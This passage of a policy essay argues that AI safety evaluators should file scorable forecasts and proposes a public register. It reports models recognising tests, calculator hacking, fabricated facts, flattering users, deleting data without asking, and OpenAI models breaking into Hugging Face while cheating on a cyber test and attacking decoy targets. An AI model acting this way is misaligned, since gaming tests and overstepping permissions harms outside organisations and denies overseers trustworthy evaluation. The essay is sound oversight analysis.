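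| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Previous rate |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Previous rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Previous rate |

The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). It correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, but its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that gain.

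The simulation did better against the older tests, with a lower penalty than theirs on six of the nine behaviours that both covered (p = 0.047). The headline result is how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rate of a disallowed type of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the older tests in seven. Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremism, where they had found no unsafe replies from any of the models and so predicted no change.

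The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* listed as a key point that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", or in 12 out of 13 cases. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers made forecasts without seeing the outcomes, each method got seven of nine right.

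Selecting the behaviours whose rates changed most also makes the simulation look better than it would to someone using it before a release. Of the 11 GPT-5.4 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was more accurate than the previous model's rate on eight. But using the previous rate amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed. This is a form of the forecaster's dilemma, and the remedy is to choose cases by the forecast instead. On the paper's rounded figures, the simulation's forecast differed from the previous rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and it was more accurate than the previous rate on four of them and less accurate on the other four.

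The third hypothesis held, since an automated audit found no new type of misbehaviour. The researchers chose the threshold so that the audit would have been unlikely to miss one by chance. At 2.9 cases per 100,000 replies, a new behaviour should appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But they assumed the audit detects anything that appears ten times. Their evidence for this is a single past case, in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release.

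### What changed after release

The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better than it should have. One had weakened the estimates from the older tests, and the other was a typo that put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

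| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against the older tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not clearly beat either the older tests or the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues report all three versions and warn that the final win over the older tests doesn't count as confirmation. Readers can see this unusual candour only because the team registered its forecasts. OpenAI disclosed less in its public summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It gave the typical error, a factor of 1.5, and the success on behaviours that had changed a lot, but did not mention that the simulation did not beat the previous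 model's rates overall.

OpenAI built the model, made the forecasts, supplied the grader and measured the outcomes. An outsider could hardly have caught the typing error, because only OpenAI can see the conversations the number is based on.

The large misses may be fixable. The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation and not from changes in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They have since replaced the part of the simulation they suspect most, but only further scored forecasts can show whether this worked.

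Better engineering won't enable the method to predict catastrophes. OpenAI says the method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Forecasts that went unscored

In a forum post about the study, the researchers wrote that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI has since published more forecasts but has found the scorecards harder to produce.

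In *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI estimated that 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break its harassment policy. In *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company said it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. It forecast 8.6 harassing replies in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI found no significant difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 on harassment, so most of the sixfold drop presumably came from changes in how it measured. The company promised to make future forecasts easier to check, which it could do by keeping each old version of the simulation and its grader until the outcomes are in.

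Scoring the forecasts might also have settled a disagreement. The April card had predicted more fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details was causing false alarms. Mowshowitz replied in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate such a flaw has to assume the worst.

OpenAI also replays its own employees' work with coding agents. For Sol, the replays predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI reports finding an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use, so the forecast seems to have been accurate.

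OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains a forecast that is still worth scoring. On 54,218 replayed tasks, the grader flagged 73 serious actions by Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. But newer models seem to recognize the replays as tests more often. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had shown such awareness, the fall was about 57%, which is reassuring, although a model may be aware of a test without showing it in its reasoning.

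### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of a million chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the chats, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

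For eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, the estimates were off by an average factor of 3.6. This rose to 4.0 when the grader could not read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot access. Across all the behaviours tracked, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. The estimates are rough, but they are accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000.

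In the main study, which used three of the five models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The estimates were much worse for behaviour connected with agents, such as falsely promising to keep working in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours in this group as for the rest. Those six are among the eight with an average error of 3.6, so the two figures must use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors probably explain the 37. The poor results are unsurprising because WildChat is old and about two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two messages from the user. The most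 worrying incidents of 2026 also involved agents.

An outsider can use WildChat to compare companies, which no developer can do with its own private data. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 of the chats, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test based on invented scenarios, and the two tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This agreement shows that the tests measure something similar, but it does not show that either predicts behaviour after release. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rarer dangers that Petri is meant to find.

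Outsiders can therefore make forecasts but can't score them, because developers keep the real rates private. If developers published those rates after each release, any evaluator with pre-release access to a model could start building a track record of predicting common misbehaviour.

### Experts and superforecasters

People have also forecast AI progress, and their clearest errors were underestimates. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome on each of the four measures of AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

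| Measure | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean log score (lower is better) | 2.60 | 1.55 |

Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.69, so both groups did badly, though the specialists did less badly.

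Biosecurity experts made a similar mistake about a skill that matters for misuse. When the institute surveyed them around the start of 2025, most did not expect an AI model to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months.

But forecasters overestimated what novices would achieve with such models. In the biology trial, far fewer novices with AI finished the core tasks than forecasters had expected. Two or three cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to score forecasts of test results separately from forecasts of harm, because someone can expect a capability too late and still expect damage from it too soon.

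None of these forecasts was about an incident involving a particular model. We can see what a score would have added by looking at what evaluators said before two such incidents.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI reported in May that the update had done well in its usual tests and that people in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update despite their concerns.

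The only verdict was the decision to release, which was a pass with no probability attached, so there was almost nothing to score. If everyone involved had stated the chance that OpenAI would withdraw the update within a month, someone who trusted the tests and said 2% would have a log score of 3.9, and an uneasy tester who said 20% would have 1.6 (lower is better). One event is little evidence, but companies update their chatbots often, and a few dozen of these forecasts might show whether testers' unease predicts trouble better than the standard tests do.

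Withdrawal is a poor outcome to score because the developer decides whether it happens. If a developer left a bad update in place, its evaluators would score well. The measured rate of flattering replies would be a fairer outcome, and deployment simulation could forecast it. The 20 behaviours in OpenAI's study include encouraging delusions and emotional dependence, but not flattery itself.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

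On 9 July 2026, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6. It rated the cybersecurity ability of the model Sol as "High", below the top level, "Critical". In OpenAI's tests, Sol could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Twelve days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the models, which included Sol, were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data.

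This incident is hard to score as a failure of the certificate, even though it looks like one. The sentence about hardened targets describes past tests and may be accurate. If we read it as a claim about what Sol can do, someone has to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. Sol acted alongside an unreleased model. A single intrusion also doesn't establish the Critical level, which OpenAI describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI could defend every part of its verdict after the incident, so the verdict can't count for or against the company in a track record.

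A scorable version might have given the chance that someone would disclose by the end of September that an OpenAI model had entered an outside organisation's systems without permission. An evaluator who said 1% would have a log score of 4.6, and one who said 10% would have 2.3, where lower is better. The forecast has to refer to disclosure because intrusions can go unnoticed. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that nobody noticed the intrusions by Anthropic's models when they happened. Until Anthropic disclosed them months later, an evaluator who had given such an event a 0% chance would have had a perfect score.

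OpenAI also warned in the July card that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though it added that "absolute rates remain low". In the later comparison with Astra, Sol's rate of serious flagged actions was 0.135%, or about one task in 740. That is low for a single user, but a company that runs 100,000 such tasks should expect about 135 of these actions. An evaluator who combined the rate with the expected number of tasks would have had a reason to give more than 1%.

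The larger problem was that no one had asked the right question. The day before the disclosure, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test that gives a model extremely difficult cybersecurity tasks with an off-limits decoy system nearby. Sol, running at maximum effort without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI designed this test with the incident in mind, so evaluators could not fairly be expected to have run exactly that test beforehand. But an evaluator who had seen such a result in June could hardly have justified a forecast of 1%.

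Astra never attacked the decoy. The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result with its own simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so the institute is unsure how it would behave in a real one. One evaluator could reasonably conclude from these results that another intrusion is unlikely, while another could conclude that one will eventually happen. If both published a probability and a date, their predictions could be scored.

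## What a public record of AI evaluators needs and what current rules provide

If evaluators published probabilities and dates, someone would still have to collect them, find out what happened and compare the two. Nobody does this for AI now, but in shipping, port authorities do it for the classification societies. An AI register would likewise need to be run by an organization that neither sells certificates nor builds models.

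### The parts of a register

Whoever keeps the record needs a list of certificates and a list of incidents. Evaluators file each certificate before the system's release and can't edit or delete it afterwards. The incident list includes near misses, such as a filter that stopped working. Both lists use the same identifier for each exact version of a system, so anyone can look up who certified the version that caused an incident. Medical devices sold in America already carry this kind of identifier, and the form manufacturers use to report injuries has a space for it.

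An entry in the public record should begin when a developer hires the evaluator, before there is a result. If five evaluators examine a model and only one certificate appears, readers will see four unfinished entries and can ask about them. Leading medical journals have similarly required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients since 2005, partly because companies had been hiding trials that went badly.

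Developers would report exposure every few months, in a unit that suits the harm, such as agent tasks for break-ins or conversations for bad medical advice. They could round heavily, since a figure to the nearest ten million tasks is good enough for scoring.

The keeper publishes the scoring rule in advance, along with a reference forecast for each type of system. The reference forecast adjusts for risk because an evaluator of autonomous agents is compared with the usual rate for agents, not the rate for customer-service chatbots.

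The keeper of the record needs a minimum sample before ranking any evaluator. It makes sense to measure that sample in expected harms rather than certificates, because detecting a tenfold error takes roughly ten harms. The keeper could publish every entry and score from the first day but rank an evaluator only once its cases would be expected to produce ten harms at the reference rate.

Finally, evaluators need a way to appeal, but only on questions of fact, such as whether the incident involved the certified version and whether the stated safeguards were running. If evaluators could also argue that their judgement had been reasonable at the time, they would contest every miss.

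### One entry from filing to score

In this invented example, a developer called Alder hires an evaluator called Northgate to assess an AI agent, Heron 3.

| Date | What goes on the register |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Alder hires Northgate |
| 1 March | Northgate files a 4% chance that, within six months of release, Heron 3 will enter an outside computer system without permission and force its owner to shut it down. The forecast assumes 20 million agent tasks, with permission checks switched on |
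| 5 March | The keeper sets the reference forecast for comparable agents at 10% |
| 8 March | Alder releases Heron 3 |
| 14 July | A supplier reports that Heron 3 broke into its ordering system, which it closed for a day |
| 7 September | The forecast period ends, and Alder reports 30 million tasks |
| 7 December | The deadline for late incident reports passes |
| 20 January 2028 | Northgate appeals, arguing that the customer had switched off the permission checks. The logs show that they were on, and the panel rejects the appeal |

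Heron 3 did half as much work again as Northgate had assumed, so the keeper has to adjust the forecast. If an evaluator gives a probability p for E tasks, and every task is equally risky, the equivalent probability for A tasks is

> 1 − (1 − p)^(A/E)

With A/E at 1.5, Northgate's forecast rises from 4% to 5.9% and the reference forecast rises from 10% to 14.6%. Because a break-in occurred, Northgate's log score is −ln(0.059), or 2.82, and the reference's is 1.92, so the register records Northgate as 0.90 worse on this entry. Without a break-in, Northgate would have scored 0.06 and the reference 0.16, so Northgate would have been about 0.10 better.

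Northgate would need nine or ten similar entries without an incident to make up for this one. If its forecasts are right, only about one entry in 17 will end in a break-in, so it will get them. But reaching ten expected harms at the reference rate would take about 70 entries, which is seven years at ten assessments a year.

The adjustment can distort the score when an incident itself reduces use. If Alder had withdrawn Heron 3 in July because of the break-in, total use would have been lower, and the formula would have reduced the probability on which Northgate was being scored. In such cases the keeper should use the figure in the original filing, which here was 20 million tasks.

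### What existing laws put on record

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its own assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require the developer to hire outside evaluators, or require anyone to state a probability. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, but from January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary that combines the incidents in anonymised form.

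If the summary counts the incidents and someone can estimate total use, it will help establish a base rate. That rate could show whether evaluators as a group are too optimistic, but not which of them are.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. California's choices still matter most for now, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how the state implements its law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

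In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the large Western developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for deaths. Signatories also send the office a report on each model that estimates the likelihood and severity of each major risk. These estimates are closer to scorable forecasts than anything California requires, but developers may give them in words rather than numbers, and the public sees at most a summary of the report.

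### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules for evaluators of any American proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House in July as H.R. 9925. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department. This requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

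By early September, the bill had not moved beyond referral to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it will lapse in January when the current Congress ends. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated version on 19 November, but Obernolte had not formally joined that version by 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The July text is still worth examining closely because it is an attempt to hold evaluators accountable for their past verdicts.

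| | California | European Union | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Developer publishes a summary at release | Developer reports to the AI Office | Developer publishes its own at release; the IVO reports at least every six months |
| Stated probability | Not required | Words are enough | Not required |
| Incident reports | To a state office, usually within 15 days | To the AI Office, within days | To the Commerce Department, within 72 hours |
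| Public information on incidents | Anonymised yearly summary | No routine publication | Anonymised yearly report to Congress |
| Public link from incident to evaluator | None | None | None, unless the government issues a final emergency order |
| Public exposure data | None | None | None |
| Score | None | None | A licence test without numbers |

An IVO would assess a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards rather than certify individual models. It would judge whether these achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard combines a forecast with a value judgement, and the IVO doesn't have to state the forecast separately. Two IVOs could both approve a developer even if one put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and the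 other at 1 in 500, because the second expected greater benefits.

### How a verifier would lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the failure and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them.

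The test's one advantage is that it can identify failures before anyone is hurt. For example, the Under Secretary could count an unnoticed gap in a filter, like Anthropic's, as a failure.

But this replaces an observed outcome with an official's opinion. After a disaster, the Under Secretary would find it very hard to conclude that the safeguards had been acceptable, and without one would have little reason to reopen an old approval. In practice, verifiers could be judged mainly on the cases that ended in disaster, which favours alarmists.

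It also punishes only wrong approvals. An IVO that wrongly called a developer's safeguards inadequate would face no penalty under this clause, although the developer might spend months on needless work. The exception makes this worse, because an IVO could protect itself by recommending a fix for every weakness it can imagine. The developer will probably skip some of them, and one of those may turn out to matter. Developers would push the other way, because they choose and pay their IVO and would avoid one that demands too much. Nothing ensures that these two pressures balance at the right level of caution.

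The clause doesn't allow for bad luck either. Suppose each approval by a competent IVO has a 2% chance of later counting as a failure, and that failures are independent. The IVO would more likely than not lose its licence by its 35th approval. With five clients and two reports a year for each, that would take three and a half years. A careless IVO with a 10% failure rate would more likely than not lose its licence by its seventh approval. The test would therefore remove bad verifiers sooner, but it would eventually remove good ones too. The list of ship classification societies avoids this by allowing for chance.

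Losing its licence would be almost the only penalty an IVO faced. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the suit concerns a death or serious injury and the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

### What the public would see

Developers would have to publish each of the IVO's regular reports within 30 days, with a summary of the findings. They could black out trade secrets, security details and several other kinds of information, but would have to explain why. An outsider could therefore collect the approvals from the developers' websites and list them by IVO, but a track record would also need the outcomes that followed.

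Outsiders would have more trouble finding out which approvals had gone wrong. If an IVO learned something that made an earlier approval invalid, it would have to tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. The publication clause covers only the regular reports, so the public could go up to six months without learning that the IVO had withdrawn its approval. The bill also does not require anyone to publish the developer's response to the recommended fixes or the IVO's opinion of that response. Readers would need both to judge whether the Under Secretary had applied the licence test fairly.

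Incidents would be even harder to trace. Developers would report them confidentially, and Congress would receive only anonymised, combined figures once a year, starting by January 2028. State attorneys general could ask for the individual reports. The main exception would arise if the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and then made the order final. The department would publish the final order with the names of the developer and the model, so anyone could check who had approved the developer's safeguards. Final orders would presumably be very rare.

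The Under Secretary could fix much of this without a new law. The bill allows regulations that add to the contents of incident reports and IVO reports, so the Under Secretary could require a common identifier in both and a probability in the IVO reports. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Picking some of these cases at random would be similar to the surprise re-checks that worked on pollution auditors in Gujarat. A regulator with both sets of reports could match them itself and publish each IVO's score.

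### The White House accord and the newer bills

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a frontier safety accord with President Trump on 29 September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set up independent committees by 31 January to review compliance with the accord.

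The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) adds that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" the companies' new internal controls are supposed to monitor. One company could hire specialists to look for sabotage while another hires an accounting firm to check its paperwork, and both would meet the deadline. Their reports could not go into one track record. But the companies are choosing auditors this month, and any company could contractually require its auditor to file a few forecasts with dates and probabilities.

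Hashim and colleagues describe two new proposals in Congress alongside Trahan's revised bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and would rely on IVOs for the testing. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Government evaluators would need a track record as much as any others, and a separate body should keep it. If the government can block releases, the register should also list the models it blocked, even though nobody will learn how most of them would have behaved.

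The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers over safety disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a state could build a register without waiting for Congress. Waiting might take a while, because *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of any federal law is unclear even though Democrats will control both chambers from January.

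### Who could keep score

Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants licensed verifiers to compete and be "accountable for real-world outcomes". It argues that lawmakers can't write perfect rules in advance, and that the government should license several verifiers, let them improve their methods, and remove those whose work fails in practice. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also praises the bill for leaving technical standards flexible.

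Officials will struggle to say which testing method is best, so there is a good case for letting verifiers choose their methods and judging them by results. But competition improves quality only if buyers can see quality and want it. Under the July text, developers choose their verifier and customers can't see which verifiers have been wrong, so verifiers would have more reason to compete on price and leniency than on accuracy.

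The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits so that developers no longer choose their own, and pay for the system through industry fees. Assignment would make auditors more independent. If it were partly random, auditors would also receive similar mixes of easy and dangerous systems, which would make their scores much easier to compare. However, companies would opt in to the fees, and if they could also opt out of assignment, a developer that wanted a lenient auditor could stay outside the system.

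A register could also record how deep each audit went, using the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January. After enough cases, the register's keeper could check whether deeper audits produce better forecasts. If they don't, developers and auditors are wasting a lot of effort on deeper access.

Insurers have a direct financial reason to track evaluators' accuracy. Suppose an insurer will pay $10 million if an agent causes a break-in, and sets its price using an evaluator's 4% forecast. If the true risk is 10%, the insurer loses an average of $600,000 on each policy. It also learns about use and losses from its customers, so it has data on both exposure and outcomes. Marine insurers faced the same problem in the eighteenth century, and their efforts to grade ships led to Lloyd's Register, now a classification society.

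However, insurers would probably keep the scores to themselves, since rivals could use them too. They also see only the losses they cover. An insurer with a $10 million policy limit pays the same for a $10 million accident as for one that kills thousands of people, so insurers are better placed to score evaluators on everyday failures than on catastrophes.

Forethought, a research nonprofit, has sketched a broader idea called reliability tracking. AI tools would gather a person's or organisation's past statements, check how well they held up and show the record to anyone reading a new statement. Tracking AI evaluators this way would need no law and could start with system cards already online. But most existing verdicts have no probability or deadline, and software can't add them afterwards. Gaps in public incident reports would also limit the record. The tools could still help by listing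 verdicts, detecting when developers quietly change their wording and flagging forecasts that have come due.

### Objections to publication

Developers treat incidents and usage figures as commercial secrets. One argument for this secrecy is that people report more of their own mistakes when the reports are confidential. American pilots, for example, can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names, and in return they usually escape penalties for unintentional violations. A register that named everyone could lead companies to search less carefully for problems.

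The keeper could avoid much of this by separating two kinds of report. Serious incidents that affected outsiders would be public, because the victims already know about them. Near misses inside a company would count toward the scores, but their details would stay confidential. When there are few models, readers may still be able to guess what happened, for example if an evaluator has certified only two systems and its score drops sharply. Updating the scores only once a year would make guessing harder.

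The security objection to publishing forecasts applies mainly to forecasts of misuse. If a 6% chance that criminals will get past one model's safeguards is published next to a 0.5% chance for another's, criminals can see which model to try first. To avoid this, an evaluator can submit a forecast without revealing it. It writes the forecast in a file with a long string of random characters and computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It publishes the fingerprint before the model's release and the file after the model's retirement. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the forecast is the original. The random characters stop people from finding the forecast early by computing fingerprints for 1%, 2% and so on. The record's keeper must allow each evaluator only one sealed forecast per question and require evaluators to reveal them all.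 Otherwise an evaluator could submit ten and reveal only the best.

Customers can't use a sealed forecast to decide whether to buy the model. Sealing makes sense for forecasts about weapons and cyberattacks, but not for those about most other harms. The regulator could see the sealed forecasts from the start.

Lawyers may object to stating probabilities. If an evaluator gives a 4% chance of a break-in and one happens, both the evaluator and the developer who released the model anyway can expect to see that figure in court. If only some evaluators state probabilities, cautious developers will hire the others. A law could prevent this by requiring a probability from every evaluator, and could bar courts from treating an honest forecast as proof of negligence. The FRONTIER Act's immunity goes much further, since it would protect even a careless IVO. A public score matters more under such a rule,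 because the victims of a careless verdict would have almost no other way to hold the IVO to account.

The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few evaluators. A ranking of four organisations with a dozen certificates each would mostly reflect luck. A bad score could also drive a small nonprofit out, and losing even one evaluator would harm the field. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four firms were left to audit most large American companies, and officials have since had reason to worry about losing another. A regulator with only two or three IVOs would be just as reluctant to revoke a licence, even if the law required it.

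This argues strongly against early rankings and automatic penalties, but less strongly against keeping the record. Each lost forecast matters more in a small field, because nobody can find out later what an evaluator believed before a release. The keeper could publish entries without ranks, ask several evaluators to forecast the same few events for each model, and compare groups, such as in-house teams and outsiders, before comparing individuals. Filing a probability takes perhaps a few hours once the assessment is finished, so even the smallest evaluators could take part.
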